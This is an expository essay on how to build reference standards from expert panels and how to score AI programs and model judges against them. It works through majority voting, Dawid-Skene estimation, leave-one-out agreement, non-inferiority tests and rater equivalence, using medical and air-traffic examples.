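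To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same conflict, in which two aircraft approached each other at right angles, four times among other situations that disguised the repetition. They classified each solution in four ways, for example by which aircraft the controller moved or which one passed in front. Every controller was consistent in at least three of the four attempts by at least one of these classifications, and ten were consistent in all four attempts.

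This standard of consistency is easy to meet by chance. When the researchers looked only at whether a controller sent the first aircraft she moved in front of the other or behind it, 11 of the 14 controllers made the same choice at least three of the four times. A controller who tossed a coin each time would have a 62.5% chance of doing so. The chance of appearing consistent under at least one of the four classifications would be higher still.

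Consistency also depends heavily on how finely the researchers classify the solutions. When Westin reanalysed the original 16 controllers' first sessions, he found one situation in which all 16 got the same aircraft to pass ahead in at least three of their four attempts. Only five also repeated the manoeuvre itself, giving the same aircraft the same kind of instruction in the same direction. A controller could therefore keep to her general plan and still reject a replay because it turned the aircraft the other way.

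To test for distrust of the source, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own solutions. Some also admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

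The nine trainees tested two displays, one of which showed more about where each aircraft could safely fly. They found the more detailed display easier to understand, but they accepted 26 of 36 suggestions overall, the same share with each display. They accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions based on their own style and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's. With so few suggestions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

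Westin and colleagues concluded that the controllers' inconsistency could explain the original rejections, but that the researchers might also have misjudged what counted as a controller's own way of solving a conflict. The later simulations, in which 34 controllers each solved six situations six times, support the first explanation. Westin and colleagues found that a few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much space they left. Distrust of automation also remains a possible explanation, because the test for it was too small to rule it out.

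### Comparing a machine with a single expert judgement

An evaluator who records one decision per case from one expert can't tell how much of the expert's disagreement with a machine comes from the expert's own inconsistency. For example, if a controller choosing between two manoeuvres repeats her earlier choice 75% of the time, even a program that always picked the manoeuvre she usually prefers would disagree with some of her answers.

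Suppose an expert who sees the same cases twice makes the same decision about 75% of the time. How many of her decisions a program could match by always choosing her usual manoeuvre depends on where she is inconsistent. If she is equally unsure in every case, she picks her usual manoeuvre about 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75), so the program would match about 85% of her decisions. If she always decides half of the cases the same way and effectively tosses a coin over the rest, it would match only 75%. An agreement rate of 80% could therefore be close to the best possible, but without the repeated decisions it would look as if the program were wrong in one case out of five.

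The program in the first of these examples agrees with the controller more often than she agrees with herself because, like the statistical models in Goldberg's experiment, it has none of her lapses.

To measure an expert's consistency, the evaluator can have her decide the same cases twice. The question must be the same both times, which it was not in MUFASA, and she should not recognise the case. To disguise a renewal request, the evaluator could change the patient's name and the order of the notes. About 50 repeated cases give a rough estimate. If a physician makes the same decision both times in 40 of 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for her consistency runs from 67% to 89%.

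The evaluator should also check whether an expert's change of decision affects safety. A controller who turns an aircraft left one day and right in the same situation the next may have kept everyone safe both times. But if a physician approves a prescription renewal in March and refers the same request in April, and the drug is dangerous for that patient, only the referral protects him.

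## Combining several opinions into one reference standard

If three of five physicians would approve a renewal request and two would refer it, the evaluator has to decide what the program should have done. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* reviews how 318 medical studies combined their experts' judgements. In 33%, the experts judged separately and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combined their answers. In 27% they discussed every case together, in 11% they discussed only the cases they had disagreed on, and in 8% a further expert broke the tie. The other 21% did not describe their procedure clearly.

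Even a detailed description can be confusing. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in one place that two physicians reviewed every heart tracing and a third settled their disagreements. Elsewhere they write that five specialists voted and a cardiologist decided when there was no majority. If all five voted yes or no, there would always be a majority, and the cardiologist would never be needed.

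### One senior expert

The cheapest method is to let one experienced person decide every case. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which concerns programs that read images of the eye, covers 167 datasets, 29 of which had a single grader.

Using a senior expert's decisions as the reference standard assumes that she makes too few mistakes to matter. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. A program that was always right would score 90% against her, and a program that copied all her mistakes would score 100%. Without a second opinion, the evaluator could not tell which program was better.

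### Majority vote and the size of the panel

In a majority vote, each expert decides alone and the most common answer becomes the standard. If n experts (an odd number) are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from n. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time are all right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. With five experts it is right in 94.2%.

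The gain from combining opinions depends on the experts making their mistakes on different cases. Suppose instead that they all learned the same outdated rule about a drug, which leads them to the wrong answer on one request in ten. On the other requests they err independently and are right 88.9% of the time, so each expert is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Experts | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one shared mistake in ten cases |
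|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

With the shared rule, no panel, however large, can do better than 90%. Voting can even make the results worse on hard cases. If each expert has a 40% chance of spotting a particular kind of dangerous request, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%.

Experts can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. If a dental X-ray does not show an infection, ten dentists looking at the X-ray will probably all miss the infection. According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, in 34 of 44 studies of dental AI, the reference standard either was a reading of the same image the AI was given or could not be determined.

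*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) reports simulations of this problem in which experts used four imperfect tests to judge whether patients had a disease. The researchers then scored a new test against the panel's judgements. The average error in the new test's estimated accuracy was the same with two, three and ten experts, because they all worked from the same four results. Making those four tests more accurate reduced the error markedly. In one scenario with ten experts, a new test that detected 75% of cases appeared to detect only 59%. An evaluator who can fund either more physicians or better laboratory data should therefore usually choose better data.

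In *Radiological staging clinical decision support model for rectal cancer lymph node metastasis*, three radiologists judged from scans of 50 cases whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and pathology later established whether it had. The radiologists were right in 62%, 60% and 50% of cases, but their majority was right in only 54%. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right in about 61%. The two less accurate radiologists more often saw cancer where there was none, and together they could outvote the third, a consultant. With 50 cases the shortfall could be due to chance, but the majority was still less accurate than two of the three radiologists.

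### Discussion and Delphi rounds

Discussion lets an expert point out something the others missed. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu, 2026), two gum specialists classified 105 patients separately and gave the same full classification to 93. They discussed the other 12 and agreed on five, and a third specialist decided the remaining seven. For data-protection reasons, the third specialist saw only the written summaries prepared for the AI models, without the charts and X-rays. If a summary was wrong, the third specialist and the models could have made the same mistake. Kızıltoprak and colleagues sensibly repeated their analysis without those seven cases.

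Discussion works well if the better argument wins, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that "strong personalities" can influence consensus meetings. Discussion can also hide how uncertain the experts were. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed each of 110 images until they were unanimous. The researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can tell whether the five agreed at once or the others gave in to one of them. Experts should therefore record their own answers before they talk.

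The Delphi method is designed to let experts exchange reasons without the influence of personalities. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts answer again, repeating the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The method relies on experts changing their minds because of the reasons they read. But they may simply move towards the group, in which case the answers converge without getting better. A careless summary can also mislead the whole panel.

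### Two panels reading the same chest X-rays

One way to test a panel's consensus is to give the same cases to a second panel. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, when developers often tested X-ray programs against a majority vote or a single reader. They collected 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals, with extra abnormal ones. Two separate panels of three American radiologists, drawn from a pool of nine, read each image.

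Each radiologist first read the image alone. Each panel then discussed its disagreements online through anonymous written comments, much as in a Delphi study, for up to two rounds, and settled any that remained by majority vote. Duggan and colleagues measured agreement between the two panels with Krippendorff's alpha. They also tried a rule that counts a finding as present if any of the three readers saw it.

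| Finding | Two single readers | Majority votes | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area of lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

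Majority voting improved agreement for every finding. Discussion then helped a good deal with fractures and fluid, and hardly at all with the rest. (The paper's abstract lists collapsed lung among the findings that discussion improved, but the figure is 0.51 before and after.)

Why the radiologists disagreed explains much of this pattern. They disagreed about fractures because some had missed them, and those who had missed one usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. The any-reader rule therefore worked as well as discussion and took less effort. Disagreements about fluid were mostly about how much fluid counts, so discussion could bring the readers' thresholds closer together. For nodules, discussion left the two panels further apart than their first votes. One panel had become more inclined to answer that there might be a nodule, which the analysis counted as "present".

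The any-reader rule misses fewer real problems but raises more false alarms. If three physicians err independently, and each catches 80% of dangerous renewal requests but also refers 10% of safe ones, the rule will flag 99% of the dangerous requests and 27% of the safe ones. It therefore suits tasks in which experts often miss real problems but seldom report false ones.

These figures measure reproducibility, and two panels can make the same mistake. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to show which panel was right. They recommend the any-reader rule for fractures, and clear thresholds with discussion for an enlarged heart or fluid. They think a majority vote may be enough for opacities and nodules, though only another kind of scan may settle the question.

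A reference standard based on a majority vote can depend heavily on who sits on the panel. Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, had five experts read 604 recordings of brain activity for signs of a prolonged seizure, which is a medical emergency. Two more experts read 382 of the recordings. A majority vote of all the experts who had read each recording gave eight such seizures. Alsherbini and colleagues then formed every possible panel of three from the five experts who had read all the recordings. Across these panels, the number of seizures found by majority vote ranged from four to 18.

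At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings. Almost all of these were clearly negative and only two were seizures, so six of the eight seizures found by the majority were among the 22 disputed recordings. Some of the researchers work for Ceribell, which makes the seizure detector under test and might welcome evidence that human readers are unreliable. That does not affect the counts, but with so few seizures, experts changing their minds about two or three recordings would make a large difference.

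Panels are not always this unstable. van Houten, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2019) found that panel diagnoses of childhood infections were highly reproducible.

### When the standard is not an independent check

A senior expert can check a panel's verdict only by judging separately. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) studied 115 heart-surgery patients who had received an injection of anaesthetic between the chest muscles. Three anaesthesiologists judged from ultrasound images whether the anaesthetic had spread properly. A fourth, with 15 years of experience, set the reference standard after seeing the same images and the other three's answers.

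The standard matched the majority of the three in all 115 cases. The three were unanimous in 70, and the senior expert sided with the majority in each of the other 45. Someone who independently sided with the majority 90% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of doing so in all 45 cases. We cannot tell from the recorded answers whether the senior expert deferred to the majority or really agreed with it every time. Either way, the senior expert's opinion never changed the result, so the standard was in effect a majority vote by the same three people whom the study then scored against it.

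Counting each expert's own vote in the majority inflated the experts' agreement with it. Three people tossing coins would each match their majority 75% of the time. Onur and colleagues used balanced agreement, which averages the match rates for successful and unsuccessful injections, so that guessing scores about 50%.

| Comparison | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts with the reference standard | 76.9–91.9% |
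| AI models with the reference standard | 44.6–66.9% |
| Experts with one another | 57.7–72.4% |
| Best AI model (Kimi K2.6) with individual experts | 55.4–64.9% |

The first two rows make the experts look far better than every model. In the last two rows, the best model agrees with the experts nearly as well as they agree with one another, while the other four models stay close to chance. Onur and colleagues state that their standard was not independent and that they cannot conclude the experts were more accurate. A reader who saw only "senior expert reference standard" and the first two rows could easily miss this limitation.

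The senior expert could have recorded an answer before seeing the other experts' answers. The researchers could also have scored each expert against a standard that excluded that expert's vote. Alsherbini and colleagues did this, and one reviewer's detection rate fell from 75% to 60%.

The system being tested can also influence the standard it is judged against. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects that the AI's reading counted towards the majority used to judge it. In *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence*, an outside expert reviewed only cases where the program and the panel disagreed, and saw both answers. Like the re-reading in the Doctronic study, this review could only raise the program's score.

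### Estimating each expert's reliability

A majority vote gives every expert equal weight. Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate experts' error rates when no answers are known. Their method assumes that every case has one true answer, and that the probability of an expert giving each response depends only on that answer. It starts with a guess at the true answers and estimates each expert's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

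Suppose three physicians decide six renewal requests, some of which are dangerous and should be referred. The first guess at the probability that a request is dangerous is the share of physicians who referred it.

| Request | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refer | refer | refer | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | refer | refer | approve | 67% | 90% |
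| 3 | approve | approve | approve | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | approve | approve | refer | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | approve | approve | refer | 33% | 17% |
| 6 | refer | approve | refer | 67% | 71% |

The first guesses add up to three dangerous requests out of six, so the estimated share of dangerous requests is 50%. Physician A referred requests 1, 2 and 6, whose guesses add up to 2.33, so A refers an estimated 2.33 / 3, or 78%, of dangerous requests. The same three requests count as 0.67 of a safe request, so A refers an estimated 0.67 / 3, or 22%, of safe ones. The same arithmetic gives 56% of dangerous requests and 11% of safe ones for B, and 78% and 56% for C.

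The second step applies these rates to each request. A and B referred request 2 and C approved it. If the request is dangerous, the probability of these three votes is 0.78 × 0.56 × 0.22, or 0.096. If it is safe, the probability is 0.22 × 0.11 × 0.44, or 0.011. Dangerous and safe requests are equally common here, so the probability that request 2 is dangerous is 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.011), or about 90%. Request 6 also had two votes for referral, but one came from C, who refers more than half of the safe requests, so the probability that it is dangerous is only 71%.

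Six requests are far too few for this method. If the analyst kept repeating the two steps on this table, B's estimated error rate would eventually reach 0, and request 6 would be labelled safe against the majority's opinion. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that the standard procedure often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this by starting from a mild assumption that raters are usually right.

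With enough data, the method can beat majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with 1,500 items in which it did so by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points when no rater was worse than chance. In another version, two raters were worse than chance and error rates depended on the true answer, and the margin was 8.7 to 10.8 points. A physician who refers too readily has error rates that depend on the true answer, with few errors on dangerous requests and many on safe ones.

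The method also needs independent errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that the responses alone are enough if there are at least three informative raters whose errors are independent given the true answer. If two of three physicians learned the same outdated rule, the method will rate them as reliable because they agree, and rate the third, who may be right, as less reliable. Including some cases with trusted answers helps. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of AI models on video and sound, fixed the answers for a carefully checked subset and used the method to estimate the rest. A medical evaluator could do the same with cases that a biopsy or a later scan had settled.

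*AGORA* (2026) points out that the method's assumptions are wrong when quality is a continuum instead of a set of classes, as when experts score how good a decision is. The method also assumes that an expert has the same error rates on easy and hard cases, although *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a variant called GLAD that also estimates case difficulty.

### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

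All these methods produce a single answer, or aim to. That makes sense if disagreement is noise around a true answer, as it is when radiologists look for a fracture. The bone is either broken or intact, and a radiologist who missed a break would want to be corrected. Some researchers, however, think disagreement is often informative, and that removing it makes the standard look firmer than it is. Jafari and colleagues took this view of their psychiatrists' conflicting scores.

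Keeping the full spread of opinion means recording every expert's answer for each case, preferably with how confident each expert was. This can be useful even when the case has a correct answer. Suppose a panel is 60% sure that each of 100 patients has a disease, and 60 of them do. If the panel must answer yes or no, it will say yes for all 100. A program that diagnosed every patient correctly would then seem to have made 40 mistakes. Simulations in *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) confirm that estimates of accuracy become biased when uncertain panels have to choose. However, only about 5% of the 318 studies in the review recorded how sure the experts were.

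Some researchers drop the disputed cases instead. The review of 318 studies strongly advises against this, because removing the hard cases makes the machine look more accurate than it is. In the seizure study, keeping only the recordings on which 80% of the experts agreed would have left two of the eight seizures. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters were unanimous on only 47.2% of 1,018 photographs, so dropping the disputed ones would have removed more than half.

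A small panel gives only a rough estimate of the spread of opinion in a profession. If three of five physicians would approve a request, the share of all physicians who would approve it could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so measuring the spread requires a larger panel than finding a majority. The share of votes for an answer is also not the probability that the answer is right, because experts can share the same mistakes. Some of the spread will come from carelessness, which is not worth preserving.

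How the evaluator should combine opinions depends on why the experts disagree. If a better test could in principle settle the question, such as whether a bone is broken or a patient's kidneys are failing, the evaluator should look for the one right answer and record how sure the panel is. If the experts agree on the facts but still choose differently, as when two controllers turn different aircraft and either choice keeps the aircraft safely apart, the evaluator should keep every option the panel considers sound.

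Many decisions involve both questions of fact and questions of judgement. Whether a patient's kidney function has fallen is a matter of fact, but how far it may fall before a physician should interrupt her metformin depends partly on how one weighs the risks. The evaluator can ask the panel about each separately, settle the first, and keep the range of answers to the second. The program must still either approve the request or refer it, so someone at the clinic has to choose a rule, such as referring any request that at least two of five physicians would refer. The evaluator should report that rule as the clinic's policy, since the panel never agreed to it.

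## Scoring the machine, or a model judge, against the panel

A program that makes the same renewal decision as a panel's physicians 82% of the time could be poor or excellent, depending on how often the physicians agree with one another. If they agree on 95% of requests, the program differs from them far more often than a colleague would. If they agree on only 80%, the program agrees with them about as often as a colleague would. The evaluator therefore needs to calculate how often one expert agrees with the others, using the same method as for the program.

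### Leaving one expert out

Scoring everyone against the panel's majority vote favours the experts, because their own votes count towards the majority. This happened in the study of heart-surgery patients. In this example, three physicians and a program decide five requests.

| Request | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C | Majority | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
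| 2 | refer | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | approve | refer | approve | approve | refer |
| 4 | refer | refer | refer | refer | approve |
| 5 | approve | refer | refer | refer | refer |

Against the majority, the physicians score 60%, 80% and 100%, an average of 80%, and the program scores 60%. A leave-one-out comparison removes the physicians' advantage:

1. Set physician A aside and compare A's decisions with those of B and C. A matches B on two requests and C on three, which makes five matches out of ten.
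2. Compare the program with B and C as well. It matches B on four requests and C on three, or seven out of ten.
3. Do the same with B set aside, then with C. B gets six matches and the program four. C gets seven and the program five.
4. Average the results. The physicians match one another 60% of the time, and the program matches them 53% of the time.

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to seven. Collecting more cases would not have removed the unfairness, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. If three experts and a program are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, each expert matches the majority in 84% of cases and the program in only 74%. Leaving out one expert at a time, and scoring both that expert and the program against the other two, gives all of them 68%. With a panel of five, the experts' unfair advantage under majority scoring is still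 about five points.

The comparison above scores the program against each remaining expert separately, not against their majority vote. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for most tasks. A majority vote would count approving a request that nine in ten physicians would refer as no worse than approving one that six in ten would refer. Scoring against individual physicians distinguishes the two mistakes, because the program matches 10% of them in the first case and 40% in the second.

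Scoring against a majority vote can even rank two programs in the wrong order. Suppose 90% of physicians would refer each of 40 requests, and 60% would approve each of another 60. A program that refers everything would match a randomly chosen physician 60% of the time, and one that approves everything would match 40% of the time. Against the majority vote of a large panel, the first program would score 40% and the second 60%.

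Resnick and colleagues make an exception for tasks with one right answer where every mistake does equal harm, however obvious the mistake. A missed tumour, for example, harms the patient just as much if most radiologists would also have missed it. For these tasks, the evaluator should score the program against the truth, such as a biopsy result. Resnick and colleagues prove that, without such a result, no panel is large enough to guarantee the right score.

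### A non-inferiority test

The program may agree with the experts more or less often than they agree with one another just by chance. A non-inferiority test checks whether the program's agreement rate could plausibly be lower than the experts' by more than a margin the evaluator sets beforehand. With a margin of five percentage points, the evaluator accepts a program that agrees with an expert up to five points less often than another expert would. In a clinic with 1,000 requests a week, that could mean 50 more disagreements each week.

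Suppose the program agrees with the experts in 82% of cases and they agree with one another in 80%. If each estimate comes from n independent cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.82 − 0.80 − 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / n + 0.80 × 0.20 / n)

With 200 cases per estimate, the lower end is −5.7 points. The program could be more than five points worse than an expert, so it fails, even though it scored higher than the experts. With 400 cases, the lower end is −3.4 points and the program passes. Failing with 200 cases means only that the evaluator has too little data to rule out a gap that large, not that the program is worse.

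The evaluator should also fix the confidence level in advance. With a 90% interval, the lower end for 200 cases would be −4.5 points and the program would pass. The evaluator should plan for a less favourable result than the one in this example. If the true agreement rate is 80% for both the program and the experts, the test needs about 1,000 cases per estimate to have an 80% chance of passing the program.

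In practice, the two estimates are seldom independent, because the evaluator uses the same cases for both. A hard case tends to lower both figures, which usually makes the difference between them more precise than the formula suggests. Three physicians who decide the same 200 requests form three pairs, but the resulting 600 comparisons are not independent. A simple solution is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. It applies only to these experts, and a different panel might give another answer.

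Some evaluators instead accept the machine if they find no statistically significant difference between it and the experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI graders. It would keep a grader whose agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with one another. A small sample makes this rule easier to pass. With 20 cases per estimate, a grader that agrees with experts 65% of the time would pass even if the experts agree with one another 80% of the time, because the interval for the difference runs from −42 to +12 points and includes zero. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge, in describing a similar rule, that detecting no difference is not evidence of equivalence. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the machine is not worse than the experts by more than a set margin.

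### Weighting disagreements by harm

A program that does nothing useful can match the experts' agreement rate. At the clinic described earlier, the two physicians each approve 90% of requests and agree with each other on 90%. A program that approved every request without reading it would also agree with each physician on 90%.

However, whenever the machine disagrees with the reference physician, it approves a request that the physician would refer. In this table, that counts as 10 units of harm, while referring a request that the physician would approve counts as 1. When two physicians disagree, and the evaluator counts each in turn as the reference, half of the disagreements are of the more harmful kind.

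| Per 100 requests | One physician against the other | Program against a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, reference refers | 5 | 10 |
| Refers, reference approves | 5 | 0 |
| All disagreements | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted harm | 55 | 100 |

The program now looks nearly twice as bad as a physician. The exact weights matter little here, because the program does worse whenever a wrong approval counts for more than a wrong referral. In closer comparisons the weights can decide the result, so someone other than the developer should set them before seeing the scores. They should reflect the consequences of each error, such as ten minutes of a physician's time for a needless referral and the risk of a hospital admission for a wrong approval. The evaluator can then report how the result changes over a reasonable range of weights.

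The non-inferiority test works the same way for average harm per case, with the margin in units of harm. But a few serious disagreements can dominate the average, which makes it imprecise unless the sample includes extra critical cases. An average can also hide a fatal mistake, so the clinic may need a separate limit on the most serious disagreements.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out comparison into a formal test for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of a person. The test checks whether the model represents the rest of the panel about as well as the person it would replace.

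For each case, the researcher sets expert j aside and calculates the share of the other experts whom the model matches, and the share whom expert j matches. Over all the cases,

ρ(model, j) = share of cases in which the model's match is at least as good as expert j's

ρ(j, model) = share of cases in which expert j's match is at least as good as the model's

Ties count towards both figures. In the table of five requests, the program does at least as well as physician A on requests 1, 2, 3 and 5, so its figure is 80%. Physician A does at least as well as the program on requests 1, 3 and 4, so A's figure is 60%.

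The model counts as winning against expert j if the data show that ρ(model, j) > ρ(j, model) − ε. Here ε is an allowance for the money and effort the model saves. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is ρ(j, model) − ρ(model, j), and s is the standard deviation, over the n cases, of the case-by-case differences that d averages. A sufficiently negative t is a win. The researcher does this for every expert, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three experts and 50 to 100 cases.

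Suppose that in 100 requests the program matches the other physicians better than A does in 12, A matches them better in 18, and 70 are ties. Ties count for both, so the shares are 82% for the program and 88% for A, which makes d 0.06, and s is about 0.55. With an ε of 0.2, t is −2.6, and the program wins if that result is still significant after the correction. With an ε of 0.1, t is −0.7, and the program does not win.

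The program can therefore win against a physician who did somewhat better. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, largely because experts cost the most. The choice of ε strongly affects the result. In their experiments, nearly all the models failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. A large ε may be sensible for sorting restaurant reviews, but it is hard to defend for decisions that could injure someone. Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice of ε should reflect how serious mistakes would be, and they allow a stricter pass mark when the stakes are high.

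Like other agreement measures, the test can also be misleading when one answer is very common. Experts who rated the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Of six models, only Mistral-v3 gave it about as often, and it passed, although its scores for the summaries as a whole had a correlation of 0.12 with the experts' scores. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare answers more weight to correct for this. They also advise reporting how well the experts agree, because the combination of careless experts and many possible answers makes ties common, which makes it easier for a model to pass.

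*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different experts labelled different cases. It replaces one expert's answer on each case with the model's and tests whether agreement within the mixed panel is non-inferior to agreement within the all-human panel. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

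### Rater equivalence

A clinic manager may want to know how the program compares with a single physician, a second opinion or a panel. Resnick and colleagues measure this with rater equivalence (which they earlier called survey equivalence), the number of experts whose combined answer would score as well as the program.

Let p(k) be the expected score of the combined answer of k experts against one further expert. Plotted against k, with straight lines between whole numbers, it forms a power curve. Then

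rater equivalence = the smallest x for which p(x) ≥ the program's score against one expert

If experts are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, and a coin toss settles tied votes, the curve begins like this:

| Experts combined by vote | Agreement with a further expert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| 4 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |

A program that agrees with individual experts 72% of the time falls between a panel of two experts and a panel of three on this curve. Its rater equivalence is 2.7, which means it matches a panel that uses three experts for about 70% of the cases and two for the rest. A program that was always right would agree with an expert 80% of the time. No panel in this example could quite reach that rate, so the program's rater equivalence would be infinite.

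Combining the experts' answers poorly makes the panels look weak and the program look good by comparison. Resnick and colleagues therefore offer a method that predicts the next expert's answer from the pattern of answers across all the cases. Each case also needs enough experts. With five, one serves as the reference, so the evaluator can measure panels of up to four and report only "at least four" for a program that beats them. The estimate tends to be too high in small samples.

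### When a model does the marking

Experts only have time to score a limited number of decisions, so developers often use a model judge instead. The evaluator can test the judge's marks in the same way as other decisions, by putting the judge in the place of the expert left out. This is worth doing even when the judge's job seems simple. In the Doctronic study, the judge missed 36 diagnoses that a physician recognised as matches.

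Even a judge that applies the same standard to every program can distort results. Suppose it passes 90% of acceptable decisions and 30% of unacceptable ones. A program whose decisions are acceptable 80% of the time gets a pass rate of 78%, and one whose decisions are acceptable 60% of the time gets 66%. The measured difference is 12 points, although the real difference is 20.

Comparing several model judges with one another can reveal bad ones without taking up experts' time. DeShong and colleagues did this with five judges that scored an AI coach for dental hygiene students. One judge flagged hallucinations in answers where no other judge found any. The researchers' checks also revealed that some of the coach's answers had been cut short. But as they point out, judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers yet, so it isn't known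 whether the remaining judges score them accurately.

### Ten pairs of research reports

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with human readers to find out whether it could judge research reports. They had developed a way to generate unusual research ideas, and an automated system ran experiments on the ideas and wrote the reports. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Five people judged each of ten pairs of reports. Each person read one pair and chose the better report, without knowing which method had produced which idea.

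The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that it follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. The conclusion holds for these ten pairs, and the comparison is fair because both percentages measure agreement with individual experts.

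Ten pairs are too few to establish much more. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%, and that figure is itself uncertain. Eight matches out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate from about 44% to 97%. Having 50 participants does not make up for this, because five opinions about one pair are little help in predicting how the judge would handle another. For the same number of judgements, 25 pairs with two experts each would have covered more kinds of report.

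The experts also disagreed with one another so often that a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual experts only 72% to 78% of the time. Finally, the judge's overall agreement rate could hide a consistent preference, perhaps for longer reports or a certain style. This would matter because Artiles and colleagues then used the judge in 224 comparisons to rank their own method against others. At the same agreement rate, the ranking could be fair if the judge's mistakes were random, but misleading if they all favoured one method.

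### Two thresholds for a judge of news reporting

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) validate a judge in two stages in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds judges that assess how AI models report the news. Senior experts explain their reasoning in interviews, and staff turn it into written standards. Other experts then independently apply the standards to the same answers. If their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below 0.67, the standards need more work, because it would be unfair to expect a judge to follow rules that experts interpret differently.

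In the next stage, the judge labels cases that the developers kept out of its calibration. A senior expert settles any disagreements among the experts, and the developers then compare the judge's labels with the experts'. The target is an F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct, with recall, the share of cases the experts labelled positive that the judge also labels positive: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

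| Task | Experts' alpha | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

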